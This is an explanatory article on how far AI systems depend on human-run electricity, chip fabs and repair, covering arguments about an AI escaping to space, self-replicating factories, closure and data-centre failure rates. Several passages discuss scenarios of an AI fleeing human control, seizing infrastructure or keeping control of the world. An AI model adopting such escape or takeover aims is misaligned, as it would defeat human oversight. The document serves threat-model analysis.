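# How far AI systems depend on human-built power, factories and defence

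## The argument that an AI could not thrive without human infrastructure

Large AI systems are software that runs in data centres, buildings full of computers powered by an electric grid. The heaviest computation runs on AI accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that specialise in training and running AI models. These chips are made in factories called fabs. People operate, repair and guard the grid, the data centres and the fabs. How much AI systems depend on this labour, and whether they could ever do without it, matters to researchers who study whether AI could escape human control and to engineers who design industry for the Moon and the asteroids.

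Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would treat people kindly because "their existence is as dependent upon ours" as ours is on the lower animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with Butler's remark and builds a formal model around it. In the model, AI systems rely on people to restore them after failures but may later learn to restore themselves.

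A narrower argument starts from the same dependence. It concerns a newly powerful AI (in popular versions, a newly self-aware one) that has no command over the industry beneath it, and it concludes that such an AI could not get far alone, even by escaping into space. The argument has no canonical author. Reconstructed from its scattered pieces, it runs:

1. Computing needs electric power, working hardware and repair.
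2. People now run the systems that supply all three.
3. An AI that does not control those systems cannot redirect them to its own ends.
4. A barren body (a moon, asteroid or planet with raw rock and perhaps ice and sunlight, but no life or industry) offers only matter and energy.
5. A probe can carry only a little equipment to such a place.
6. So leaving Earth would not let the AI develop.

The claims about power, hardware and repair appear most fully in an essay by the research group AI Impacts about a different scenario, in which an AI kills everyone at once. AI Impacts points out that people run the power plants and manufacture replacements for the countless parts that break. GPUs last about five to seven years. A few key firms, scattered across the world, handle each step of making new ones, and much of the know-how is in their engineers' heads. AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed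 everybody would probably doom itself too. An AI that fled to an asteroid would be worse off in one respect, because it would lack everything people had built as well as the people themselves.

The weak step in the reconstruction is the last one. A small load of equipment is no obstacle if it can grow. Engineers call such a load a seed factory, a starting set of machines meant to grow into a full industry using local materials. The conclusion therefore needs the further premise that no seed factory small enough to launch could ever grow into an industry that makes its own chips, power equipment and machines. Whether this is true depends on closure, the share of what a system needs for its own upkeep and copying that it can make itself, and on how long the system can count on importing the parts it can't make, typically microchips.

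### The case for leaving

The entertainment site Uproxx took the opposite view in an article from about August 2014. It argued that an AI which saw people as a threat would run away "as fast as a booster rocket could carry it" rather than fight them. The article responded to the warning in Elon Musk's weekend tweets about Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (Newcomb, 2014) covered the same warning for ABC News on 4 August.

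The argument is that robots are expensive, so their designers teach them to minimise risk and the use of resources. A war on humanity would be difficult, would depend on untested technology and would probably fail. Leaving Earth looks less risky and less demanding. Satellites are well tested and widely available, an AI needs no oxygen or food, and people are less likely to follow it to a harsher place. Uproxx says the AI needs only "resources and electricity, easily collected from solar panels and asteroids". Hijacking a satellite and some mining robots would be enough.

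Uproxx is right about the sunlight and the oxygen, but the rocket, the satellite and the mining robots are all human infrastructure, so the plan depends on what it is supposed to make unnecessary. In 2014 there were also no mining robots at work in space for anyone to hijack. Uproxx refers to "resources" without addressing the mining, refining, purification and chip-making needed to turn an asteroid into a replacement processor. A processor on a solar-powered satellite might well keep running for years, so the AI could survive for a time, but it would have no way to replace the processor when it failed.

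Some experts also expect AI to go to space. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* reports a keynote by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who said that most resources lie outside Earth's thin biosphere and that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. Futurism's *AI Will Colonize the Galaxy by the 2050s* quotes his 2016 prediction of "trillions of self-replicating robot factories on the asteroid belt" in 2050. These views are consistent with the claim that a barren body offers only matter and energy, because Schmidhuber's AIs have the self-copying factories that the sceptical argument assumes an escaped AI would lack. He also pictures AIs travelling by radio at the speed of light, which can only work where a receiver and a computer are already in place.

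So the two sides mostly agree about what is out there. They disagree about what an AI could bring with it, or send ahead.

### Why self-awareness does no work

The premises of the sceptical argument do not depend on sentience, although the argument often begins, as Uproxx's story does, with an AI that "becomes sentient". If two AI systems had the same skills, goals and access to equipment, but only one were conscious, every premise that held for one would hold for the other. Becoming conscious would not give an AI the equipment it needs, such as a spare power transformer.

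Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the general version of this point. They treat autonomy as a property of how engineers build and deploy a system, with no assumption about consciousness, and they note that cognitive ability does not automatically confer physical or economic power. They write a system's effective power as

P = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

where c stands for relevant cognitive capabilities, a for autonomy, r for access to resources, d for the authority people have delegated to it, k for coordination with other systems and people, and η for the surrounding institutions and controls. They leave F unspecified, so the formula is a checklist and can't measure anything. It is still a useful checklist here, since intelligence is only one entry and consciousness is not on it at all.

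For the question of dependence, the list reduces to three requirements: an AI needs the skill to do repairs, a goal that the repairs serve, and control of the equipment to carry them out. AI Impacts concedes that a system with no long-term goals has no particular reason to preserve its power supply.

Sienicki and Sienicki also reject the objection that AI is harmless because it has no body. An AI can have physical influence through software interfaces, organisations and people who act on its output, as well as through robots. This counts against the claim that an AI cannot redirect infrastructure it does not control.

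### Controlling, renting and rebuilding

"Control" could mean the power to redirect something, ownership of it, or command over it. In the first sense, that claim is true by definition and so uninformative. In the other two it is false, because customers who own no power station direct electricity to their own purposes every day.

An AI with money, or with a person willing to spend money for it, could rent computing power without controlling the data centre. It would be paying a supplier to run the equipment, and the arrangement would last only as long as the supplier agreed to it.

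Controlling infrastructure means deciding what the equipment does and being able to stop others from switching it off, which doesn't require being able to do the work. Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR and edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. An AI that depends on people could therefore still be dangerous. World of Weird Things' *would an artificial superintelligence just leave humanity alone?* (2015), an early popular statement of the dependence premise, argued that a superintelligent AI would need vast amounts of space and energy, both of which people control. An uncooperative one would therefore be more likely to come into conflict with us than to go its own way.

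Rebuilding means being able to make the equipment again from raw materials, and it is by far the hardest of the three. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a debate with Cotra, the journalist Timothy B. Lee asks what would happen if every employee of the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind. Lee thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs because they would lack tacit knowledge, which workers gain from experience and never write down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from producing a particular fault. Cotra replies that automating this work is profitable, so companies will have trained AI systems on it, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both replies are about future systems. Lee's example still shows that running a fab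 requires much more than seizing it, and that building another requires even more.

On a barren body only rebuilding counts. Nobody there has anything to rent out, and there is nothing to seize.

### Running, replacing and growing

"Could AI survive without us?" has at least three answers, because it can mean three things.

The useful measure of an AI system's ability to keep running is its run-down time, which is how long it works after outside supplies and repair stop. This depends heavily on the system, since a data centre on a public grid needs the whole grid to stay up, while a single chip wired to a solar panel needs no grid. Cotra writes that to avoid shutting down permanently, AI systems would have to counteract decay continuously, probably by operating swarms of robots that maintain the power supply and the buildings.

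Cotra treats replacing worn hardware as the far end of maintenance, but it should be a separate threshold, because swapping in a spare board takes manual work, while making the spare requires a chip fab. Stockpiling spares only delays the need for one. If accelerators last five to seven years, as AI Impacts says, a population of AI systems would have to replace between a seventh and a fifth of its accelerators every year just to stay the same size.

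Cotra notes that AI systems could at first grow without new hardware by distilling themselves into smaller models or making their code more efficient, which would fit more copies on the same chips. Once those gains ran out, growth would require mining high-purity quartz, turning it into silicon wafers, etching the wafers into chips, and constructing buildings and power sources for them. Growth over many orders of magnitude would also require finding new materials and energy sources as the old ones ran short, and protecting the whole system against hazards such as geomagnetic storms.

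Growth also makes dependence on human repair a bigger problem for AI systems. In Lo and Zhao's model, people can restore only a limited number of failed systems, so as the AI population grows, less help is available for each one.

Cotra's own milestone, self-sufficient AI, is at the top of this scale and would amount to a machine civilisation that did not need humans. In January 2026 she defined it as a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure behind them (chips, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and robots to build and maintain that industry) such that the AIs could "keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely" if every human suddenly died. She thinks this is more likely than not within ten years.

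Cotra's definition requires the robot bodies, mines and fabs to be already in place and working under AI control. She observes that an AI might be able to run every power plant on Earth while people still ran them. If those people then died, the AI might struggle to build robots fast enough to save the grid. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of Ethereum, had proposed a similar test for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Coinlive reposted: if all humans disappeared and the AI went into a robot body, could it continue civilisation independently? His test assumes the AI has a body and covers only its ability. Cotra considers her requirement an advantage of her definition, because she expects companies to automate the whole chain quickly once AI can handle it.

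The difference matters a great deal for an AI that flees Earth, because it can take its ability along, more or less as a file, but must leave behind what others have deployed. An AI that easily passed Buterin's test could land on an asteroid and still be far from self-sufficient in Cotra's sense.

AI could also be partly self-sufficient. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra observes that removing the humans from any major sector of the economy has always cut its output by 100%. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which the loss first falls below 100%, so that machines alone produce something, however slowly. "Parity" comes when removing the AIs would reduce output more than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would raise output. Adequacy in making chips and power would be unprecedented, but it would not by itself get AI past the replacement threshold.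 If unaided machines made chips at a hundredth of the normal rate, old chips could easily fail faster than new ones arrived.

Another measure of dependence is the number of people AI systems need. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's systems takes tens of millions, and she wants someone to map the whole chain and track the number as it falls. Lee doubts that it could drop to a few thousand, even if AI directed workers through earpieces. A necessary mine in Chile, for example, would still need somebody on site to do the one per cent of the job that robots can't.

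### What could confirm or refute each premise

Hardly anyone disputes that computing needs power, hardware and repair. Operating experience from data centres can show how quickly systems fail when one of these stops. The claim that people supply all three describes the present. Studies of data centres and chip supply can check it, but only forecasts can suggest how long it will stay true. Reports of attacks, disruptions and shutdowns are evidence about who can redirect the equipment or switch it off.

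The claims about barren bodies are harder to test because nobody has built an industry on one. The theory of self-copying machines describes what such an industry would have to contain, engineering designs estimate how large a seed it would need, and experiments show which parts of those designs work. A design is weaker evidence than an operating record because it can include machines that nobody has made yet. Engineering evidence also cannot show whether an AI would want to leave, since that depends on its goals.

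## Theory: what a machine needs to repair and copy itself

Samuel Butler's 1872 satirical novel *Erewhon* describes a country whose people wrecked their more complicated machines after reading a treatise about where the machines might lead. Butler had tried out the idea in newspaper articles in New Zealand, beginning with *Darwin among the Machines* in June 1863. The treatise considers the objection that although machines may improve quickly, they have no reproductive system, because people have to make them.

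Its fictional author replies that many plants can't reproduce unaided either. Red clover needs the bumblebee to fertilise it, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. He calls the bee "a part of the reproductive system of the clover" and says people could be part of the machines' system in the same way. He adds that no steam engine ever made another by itself. Specialised machines make each of the parts, and assembling them is another job within a larger system.

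The clover reply shows that something can have a reproductive system in Butler's sense and still depend on something else to reproduce, as clover leaves no seed in a field without bees. The remark about steam engines is more useful because it identifies the whole collection of machines as the thing that must be able to copy itself. A lathe doesn't need to make another lathe by itself if the collection can make every machine in it.

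### Von Neumann's self-copying machine

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out the logic of a machine that can copy itself. He presented it at a symposium in September 1948, in a lecture titled *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and again in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, which were published after his death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

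He started from a conflict between two intuitions. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, which suggests that each generation of machines must be simpler than the last. Yet living things produce offspring as complicated as themselves, and have become more complicated over long periods. Self-copying also seems to require an endless description. To build a copy of itself, a machine needs a complete description of itself, and if that description is part of the machine, it must include a description of the description, and so on.

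Von Neumann's design has three working units and a tape:

- The constructor, A, reads a description of any machine and builds that machine from parts.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description it receives, without acting on what the description means.
- The controller, C, switches A and B on in the right order and releases the finished product.
- The instruction tape, written φ(X), describes how to build some machine X. It is a chain of rigid pieces that the machine reads like punched tape.

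A designer first specifies A, B and C completely, then writes the tape φ(A + B + C) and inserts it. Copying then takes three steps:

1. C starts A, which follows the tape and builds a second A + B + C. The new machine has an empty slot where its tape should go.
2. C starts B, which makes a duplicate of the tape.
3. C inserts the duplicate into the new machine and turns it loose.

The result is two complete machines, each of the form (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). The tape never has to describe itself, because the constructor (A) follows the tape's instructions while the copier (B) only duplicates it. None of the three units can reproduce alone. In the 1949 version, the constructor consumes the tape as it reads, so the copier makes two copies beforehand and the parent ends up with no tape. The volume's editor notes that making three copies would leave both machines able to reproduce.

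The same design can also make useful equipment, such as solar panels or diggers. If the tape describes A + B + C + D, where D is any other machine, each round of copying also produces a D. Mistakes in the tape pass to the offspring. An error in the description of A, B or C usually leaves the next generation unable to reproduce, while an error in the description of D produces an altered D in every later generation. A self-copying industry would therefore have to protect its instructions from errors as carefully as it maintains its equipment.

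Von Neumann also thought that machines below a certain level of complexity can make only machines simpler than themselves. He guessed that this threshold was in the millions of parts, for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part. According to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for machines that could evolve, and regarded mere self-copying as trivial because crystals do it. His guess is therefore not an estimate of the smallest possible seed factory. His constructor can build anything that its kinds of part allow. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of the field, quotes a critic who calls this "absurdly overkill" for a machine that only has to copy itself.

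### The sea of ready-made parts

The machine floats in a reservoir that holds an unlimited supply of every part it needs. It picks up a part, tests what kind it is, and either uses it or lets it go. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982), in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a NASA summer study, call the reservoir a "sea" of spare parts. They object that the machine is given its parts and that the parts are already fairly sophisticated.

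Von Neumann said that by assuming the parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. He also left fuel and energy out of his first design, intending to add a battery later. In three talks to friends in June 1948, he described eight kinds of part: a girder, a muscle that contracts on a signal, a welding device, a cutting device and four that processed signals. Those four did the job that microchips do now, and the machine found them floating past instead of making them.

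How hard it looks for a machine to copy itself depends on which parts it is given. Freitas and Gilbreath imagine a robot that "reproduces" just by pushing a fuse into another, otherwise complete robot, but someone else has done nearly all the work. Von Neumann also saw the opposite problem, that a theory starting from single atoms gets caught up in the details of physics before it reaches the question of organisation. He used common sense to choose the size of the parts, which is reasonable in a study of logic. An engineer on a barren celestial body doesn't have that choice, because the parts must be made from rock.

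The NASA study ranked the practical goals by difficulty. The easiest is a system that duplicates itself from supplied parts and subassemblies, as von Neumann's does. It is harder to start from feedstock, meaning refined materials such as metal bar or powder, and harder still to start from raw materials alone. Von Neumann proved that self-copying machines are logically possible, but his proof gives no reason to think that a particular factory could copy itself from lunar soil.

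### Four kinds of closure

Engineers approach the missing half of the problem through closure, which Freitas and Merkle break down into several kinds:

- *Matter closure*: the system can process materials in every way that its own construction requires.
- *Parts closure*: it can make every component that would lie on the floor if somebody took the whole factory to pieces.
- *Energy closure*: it can generate enough power, in the right forms, to run all of this.
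- *Information closure*: it can direct every process without outside control.

A system can have one kind of closure and lack another. A factory might extract all the silicon it needs and still be unable to make a chip. A fully closed system still takes in rock and sunlight, which it collects from its surroundings by itself, so Freitas and Merkle see no conflict between full closure and the laws of thermodynamics.

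On whether full closure is possible, Freitas and Merkle quote a researcher named Friedman, who pointed out that the factories of the United States, taken together, can evidently make more factories. Some critics answer that this economy includes human beings, who have to reproduce for it to continue. Freitas and Merkle reply that people who never aged could run it for ever, and that a system which makes its own structure counts as self-replicating whoever controls it. Their reply is fair as a matter of definition, but it doesn't help to show that the machines could carry on without people, who provide the control and much of the labour.

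Their proof of information closure is the computer virus, which spreads without supervision. But a virus is in much the same position as von Neumann's machine, because someone else built and powers every computer it reaches.

Freitas and Merkle's example of parts closure is Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, begun in 1918, which they credit with nearly 100% closure in making cars. It took in iron ore, coal, limestone and rubber and made its own steel, glass, tyres and engines. To copy itself, the complex would also have had to make its blast furnaces, presses and hundred miles of internal railway.

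An AI might provide information closure itself. The alternative is teleoperation, in which people control the machines from a distance, but Ellery notes in *Are Self-Replicating Machines Feasible?* (2016) that a fast-growing population of machines on the Moon would soon become too large for humans to supervise. An AI on site would remove that limit if it had the skills. It would also need computers to run on, so information closure would then depend on parts closure for chips, which are among the hardest parts to make.

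The NASA study set three tests that go beyond listing the necessary processes: whether the factory can make every part, whether it can make enough of each, and whether it can make them fast enough. A factory that fails any of these tests needs more equipment, which may create new shortfalls. If a factory lacks ball bearings, its designers can add a grinding machine, but that machine needs abrasive wheels, a motor and perhaps bearings of its own. *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA engineering paper from the same summer (Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, 1980), also discusses closure and the production of universal parts as problems for any such design.

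### Imports and fixed stocks

Freitas and Merkle report that early studies of space manufacturing estimated attainable closure at 90 to 96%, but only for specific applications that did not involve self-replication. The remaining 4 to 10% consists of "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. They are named after vitamin C, which most other vertebrates can make but humans must get from food.

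The cost of importing vitamin parts follows from simple arithmetic. Let a factory have mass M and closure c, counted by mass. Each copy then needs imports of (1 − c)M. Starting from one factory, k doublings produce 2^k − 1 new ones, so the total import bill is

I = (1 − c) × M × (2^k − 1)

As an illustration, take a factory of 100 tons and let it double ten times, which makes 1,023 new copies.

| Closure by mass | Imports per copy | Imports for ten doublings |
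|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 tons | 10,230 tons |
| 96% | 4 tons | 4,092 tons |
| 99.99% | 10 kg | 10.23 tons |

At 96% closure, 4,092 tons of imports yield 102,300 tons of factory, but the demand for imports grows as fast as the number of factories. The tenth doubling alone adds 512 copies and needs 2,048 tons. Demand grows faster still if each machine makes two offspring per generation. Ellery calculates that one such machine would lead to 1,594,323 machines after 13 generations, and at 4 tons each the imports would come to about 6.4 million tons.

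No supply line is likely to keep doubling in step with the factories. If 40 tons arrive every year, the 96% factories can add ten copies a year, whether there are already ten of them or a thousand. Growth then becomes linear instead of exponential. Freitas and Merkle describe an estimate that a 100-ton payload of equipment on the Moon would take 6,000 years to make a million tons of solar cells if it couldn't copy itself, and less than 20 years if it could.

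An AI that has fled can't count on any deliveries, so it has only what it carried. With a stock of imported parts S, a machine of mass m and an imported fraction f, the number of copies it can make is

n = S / (f × m)

rounded down to a whole number. Consider a 100 kg probe that imports 30% of its mass and carries 300 kg of spare parts, again purely as an illustration. Each copy uses 30 kg of the stock, so the probe and its descendants make ten copies between them and stop. If they double each round, one probe becomes two, then four, then eight. The stock runs out during the fourth round, with eleven probes in existence. The expedition launched 400 kg and ended with 1,100 kg of machinery, none of which can reproduce. Any spares that go on repairs come out of the same 300 kg.

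The formula also supports the sceptic's case less than it might seem to. If only 0.01% of the probe's mass had to come from Earth, the same 300 kg would be enough for 30,000 copies. Together they would make up 3,000 tons of machinery, and an industry of that size might be able to start making the remaining 0.01% itself. A fixed stock allows a limited amount of growth, so the outcome depends on whether the industry can reach full closure before the stock runs out.

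### Failure, repair and the condition for growth

The discussion so far has assumed that machines last forever. Von Neumann didn't believe they could be made completely reliable. He called precautions against failure palliatives, and thought the best a designer can do is make most failures non-fatal. The problem gets worse with size. If a machine has a million parts, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day, and stops when any part fails, it has only a 37% chance of lasting the day. A self-copying system, which von Neumann guessed would need millions of parts, must therefore tolerate faults or repair them continually.

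Repair starts with finding the fault. Von Neumann explained that designers made the computers of his time stop at the first error so that an engineer could locate it. The engineer would divide the machine in two, see which half was at fault, and repeat. This method gets much harder with two or three faults at once and fails with many. Living things keep working despite a great many errors. He thought this was probably because their parts have considerable autonomy and can reorganise themselves. A system that has to repair itself would need similar abilities, or a repairer that always reaches the first fault before the next few occur.

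Some parts nobody can mend, only replace. If each of N₀ chips faces a constant risk of failure and the mean life is τ, the expected number still working after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × e^(−t/τ)

Suppose an AI has 10,000 chips with a mean life of six years, in line with the AI Impacts estimate for GPUs. If the risk of failure is constant, about 3,700 remain after six years and 1,000 after about 14. This too is an illustration, not a forecast. It assumes that an old chip is no more likely to fail than a new one, whereas hardware that wears out tends to fail around the same time, near the end of its life. Measured failure rates in data centres are a better guide to the real numbers.

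Keeping all 10,000 chips in service would take about 1,670 replacements a year. A store of 5,000 spares would last three years if none deteriorated on the shelf. After that, the number of working chips would decline as it would have without spares.

To grow, the machines must be built faster than they fail. If each machine adds b working copies a year and a fraction d of the population fails each year, then

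dN/dt = (b − d) × N

and the population grows only if b is greater than d. With a constant risk of failure d is 1/τ, so on average a machine must finish a copy in less time than it lasts. When b exceeds d, the doubling time is 0.69/(b − d). For machines with a mean life of six years, one copy every two years gives a doubling time of about two years. One copy every five years still gives growth, but the doubling time is 21 years. At one copy every seven years the population shrinks.

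Delay also affects how fast a population of machines grows. Freitas and Merkle give a formula for a population of D^n after n generations with D daughters per machine, which fits machines that retire after completing a brood. If every daughter takes equally long to build, the population grows fastest with broods of about three. In twelve building periods, broods of two or four produce 64 machines and broods of three produce 81. If the parents never retired and each daughter began copying at once, the same twelve periods would produce 4,096.

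Failures also limit how many factories a steady flow of imports can sustain. The factories in the earlier example together receive 40 tons a year, enough for ten copies. If each factory lasts 20 years on average, their number levels off at about 200, because the ten built each year then only replace the ten that fail. If the deliveries stop, the number falls.

### Why a small gap can stop everything

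Closure by mass is a convenient but misleading measure, because a factory needs all of its essential parts at once. A digger missing only its controller may be 99% complete by mass, but it can't dig. The growth condition has to hold separately for every kind of essential part, and the part that is slowest to produce limits how fast the whole system can grow.

Chips are the standard example because the equipment for making them is so much heavier than the chips themselves. Freitas and Merkle quote Friedman's comment that it takes many tons of equipment to produce a few ounces of microchips. Supplying those few missing ounces could mean adding a whole new industry, which would also have to copy itself. Ellery says a chip foundry uses around 30 physical and chemical processes and large stocks of reagents, and considers it "totally infeasible" as part of a self-replicating system.

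Freitas and Merkle think this applies only to machinery of ordinary size. They compare a chip-making machine, which might weigh 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it, with a molecular manipulator arm proposed by the engineer K. Eric Drexler. The arm would have about four million atoms in some 50 parts, so it would weigh only about 50 times as much as an average part. At a million atoms a second, it could assemble its own mass in four seconds. If such arms worked, the usual argument for importing chips would no longer hold. However, these figures come from a design, and a factory has to do more than place atoms quickly.

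Recycling is a more modest way to stretch a stock of materials. *Artificial Intelligence for Interstellar Travel* (Hein and Baxter, 2018) describes a probe that carries bulk material and a 3D printer, makes components as it needs them and recycles the old ones. If the probe recovers 90% of a scarce material each time, a given stock supports ten times as many replacements. This helps with upkeep much more than with growth, since every additional machine ties up material for as long as it exists. Recycling also recovers only a part's materials, so a failed processor yields a little silicon and metal, and turning those back into a processor still takes a fab.

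Substitution works when something local can do the same job. Powerful electric motors often use permanent magnets that contain rare-earth elements, which Ellery considers too scarce in lunar soil. He therefore prefers a motor with wire coils in both its fixed and moving parts, which needs no permanent magnets. More generally, he argues that the only way to reach closure is to redesign the whole system around fewer materials, kinds of part and manufacturing processes.

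For electronics, Ellery would give up modern chips and look at simpler devices such as relays and vacuum tubes. He accepts that this rules out present-day computers and software. Such a controller might be enough for a digger or a furnace, but not for a large AI model. The biggest computer von Neumann knew of in 1949 had about 20,000 tubes, while a single AI accelerator now has tens of billions of transistors. A factory redesigned this way might keep copying itself while the AI directing it still depended on chips brought from Earth.

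## Observed dependence: electricity, cooling and repair in data centres

Today's data centres can run on the chips they already have, but they need constant electricity and cooling, and in a large cluster something fails every day. A large model stops within a second of losing power. It can run for a few minutes without cooling, and perhaps for months or years without spare parts and people to fit them.

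### Power and heat

Data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That is an average of about 55 gigawatts (GW). The IEA expects them to use 950 TWh in 2030, or about 3% of world electricity demand. AI-focused data centres are growing fastest, and used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024.

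A traditional data centre draws 10 to 25 megawatts (MW). Large AI centres can exceed 100 MW, which the IEA equates to the electricity use of 100,000 households. The largest one under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households, or about 2 GW by the same conversion. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, which tracks the largest sites, found that the record for power use has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

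In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues at Meta describe a cluster that spreads about 100,000 GPUs over several buildings. If each GPU needs about 1.4 kilowatts (kW), including its share of the servers and cooling, the cluster draws around 140 MW.

When the grid fails, batteries typically carry a data centre for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Operators commonly store enough diesel for a day or two and arrange deliveries in case an outage lasts longer. Generators supplying a 100 MW load would burn roughly 600,000 litres a day, or about 20 road tankers. Batteries are also used in normal operation to smooth the power an AI data centre draws, which can swing by more than half the centre's rated capacity within a second.

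Some American data centre developers who can't get a grid connection soon enough are building gas-fired power stations on site. The IEA calculates that a reliable supply from such a station requires 30 to 70% more generating capacity than the site's demand. These sites don't need the grid, but they usually need a pipeline and people to supply gas through it.

Nearly all the electricity a data centre uses turns into heat. According to the IEA, an AI data centre has to remove as much heat from one server rack as 30 gas boilers produce. If the pumps stopped while 100 kW was going into 200 litres of coolant, the coolant would warm by one degree about every eight seconds. The chips would have to slow down or switch off within a few minutes, however much electricity was available.

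### What breaks

Training a large model links thousands of GPUs so closely that one failure can stop them all. Salpekar and colleagues recorded 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a recurring job with about 32,000 GPUs, or about nine a day with eight GPUs to a server. Hardware caused 78% of the interruptions. The fast memory packaged with each GPU was the largest cause, at 22.9%, while cooling caused only two of the 678 interruptions in the log.

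Meta's 2024 log for its Llama 3 model listed 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about 3.8 a day per 1,000 servers. Reliability seems to have improved since the earlier log, although the two logs may not count interruptions in the same way.

Failures are more frequent in larger clusters. Salpekar and colleagues expect one every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, whereas scaling up the rate from their smaller job would give one about every 50 minutes. If each failure stalled the whole cluster for ten minutes, the cluster would do useful work only 44% of the time. Their remedy is to restart only the group of GPUs containing the fault while the others keep running, which raises the figure to 80%.

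These numbers overstate how much server failures would threaten an AI trying to survive. A model that is only answering queries, or running for its own purposes, can run as many separate copies and doesn't need 100,000 GPUs working in sync. If a server fails, only the copies on that server stop.

### How many faults need hands

An interruption also doesn't always mean that a part has broken. Logs often record the symptom and how long the job was down, but not whether anybody had to work on the hardware. The clearest count comes from *DumpsterCluster* (Cao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes a year of running a small and unusual cluster of 128 second-hand Nvidia V100 GPUs, a model released in 2018. Only eight of the 58 incidents (13.8%) required a replacement part, and restarts or reboots fixed the rest. Cao and colleagues had stress-tested the GPUs and rejected unsuitable ones before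 they began, and they kept 10% more GPUs than they needed.

The share of faults that software can clear looks similar in newer systems. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that 89 of the 99 failures recorded in one training deployment resolved automatically. It notes that these figures describe recovery, not how often failures happened. Many of the faults that stopped whole servers were power faults, which the hosting company fixed promptly.

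Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, counted 17 failures among 504 of Nvidia's much newer B200 GPUs over 55 days (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026). Five were in NVLink, the connection between GPUs in the same server. Software can perform the GPU reset needed to clear an NVLink fault and the server reboot needed when a GPU drops off its server's internal connection. Lablup also describes one GPU that technicians replaced after its server could no longer detect it.

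ByteDance's logs support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists about 55,000 incidents in three months. Only 311 are listed as GPU memory errors, unavailable GPUs or disk faults, while 9,582 were people stopping a job to change its code or data. An AI running without people would have fewer of these manual stops. But the most common entry, an error in the software layer that runs programs on the GPU, can come from bad code or a bad chip, so the true number of hardware faults is probably higher than 311.

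Automatic recovery also has limits. Lablup's cluster had 63 servers for a job that needed 60, so the software could not restart the job when more than three were out of action. Only four of 12 series of automatic retries got the job running again. Meta's engineers had to investigate 37 interruptions from numerical errors, some of which came from chips that gave wrong answers without reporting a fault. They traced all 37 to seven servers, and each search took between several hours and several days.

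A fault can last a long time if nobody has planned for it. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied 1,168 GPUs in the Delta supercomputer in Illinois over 855 days. GPU servers were available 99.5% of the time, but during testing one memory error persisted for 17 days because no monitoring was in place to trigger the reset that would have cleared it.

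### How long the hardware lasts

Published failure rates vary widely. At the high end, *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2 to 5% a month, many needing vendor repair. Without repairs, half the hardware would be gone after 13 to 34 months if every failure were permanent. The actual loss would be slower because some failed machines would work again after a reboot.

AI Impacts' estimate that a GPU lasts five to seven years may be too low. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has collected evidence that they can last longer. Google says it has eight-year-old AI accelerators running at full use, and in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server with A100 GPUs, a model from 2020. Both companies employ technicians, so these claims are about accelerators that receive maintenance and spare parts.

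Network equipment is a smaller concern. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that 0.057% of the links between servers and their nearest switch at Alibaba fail each month, which works out to under 1% a year.

Repairs can depend on outside suppliers even when a data centre has its own staff. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that, during about five months of operation with roughly 2,000 accelerators, the accelerator supplier's servicing schedule was the main limit on how fast broken servers could return to use.

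### Two years with nobody inside

Microsoft has run the closest thing to a direct test of an unattended data centre. In 2018 its engineers sank a sealed steel cylinder of servers off Orkney, and they brought it up on 9 July 2020. Only eight of the 855 servers had failed, according to the BBC's *Microsoft's underwater data centre resurfaces after two years*. Xataka On's *Microsoft’s Undersea Data Center Has Been a Success* gives the total as 864. Microsoft puts the failure rate at one-eighth of that in a control group on land.

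More than 99% of the servers lasted two years without anyone touching them, which is good evidence that computers don't need constant hands-on care. Some of the faults on land may come from people bumping into equipment, as well as from oxygen and humidity.

The cylinder still depended on outside support. A cable brought electricity from the shore, the sea took away the heat, and staff on land could manage the software. It also held ordinary servers rather than racks of AI accelerators running at full power. Two years is too short to show when the parts would begin to wear out together. Microsoft has since ended the project.

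### AI diagnoses, people repair

AI already does much of the diagnosis of faulty machines at Google. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has run for six months in more than 50 of the company's clusters. The AI uses the results of hours of tests to identify which of a machine's 100 or more replaceable parts caused the fault, then prescribes a repair. For a faulty processor, a technician first removes the chip and puts it back. If that doesn't work, the technician replaces the chip, and then the motherboard if necessary. The machine is tested again after each attempt.

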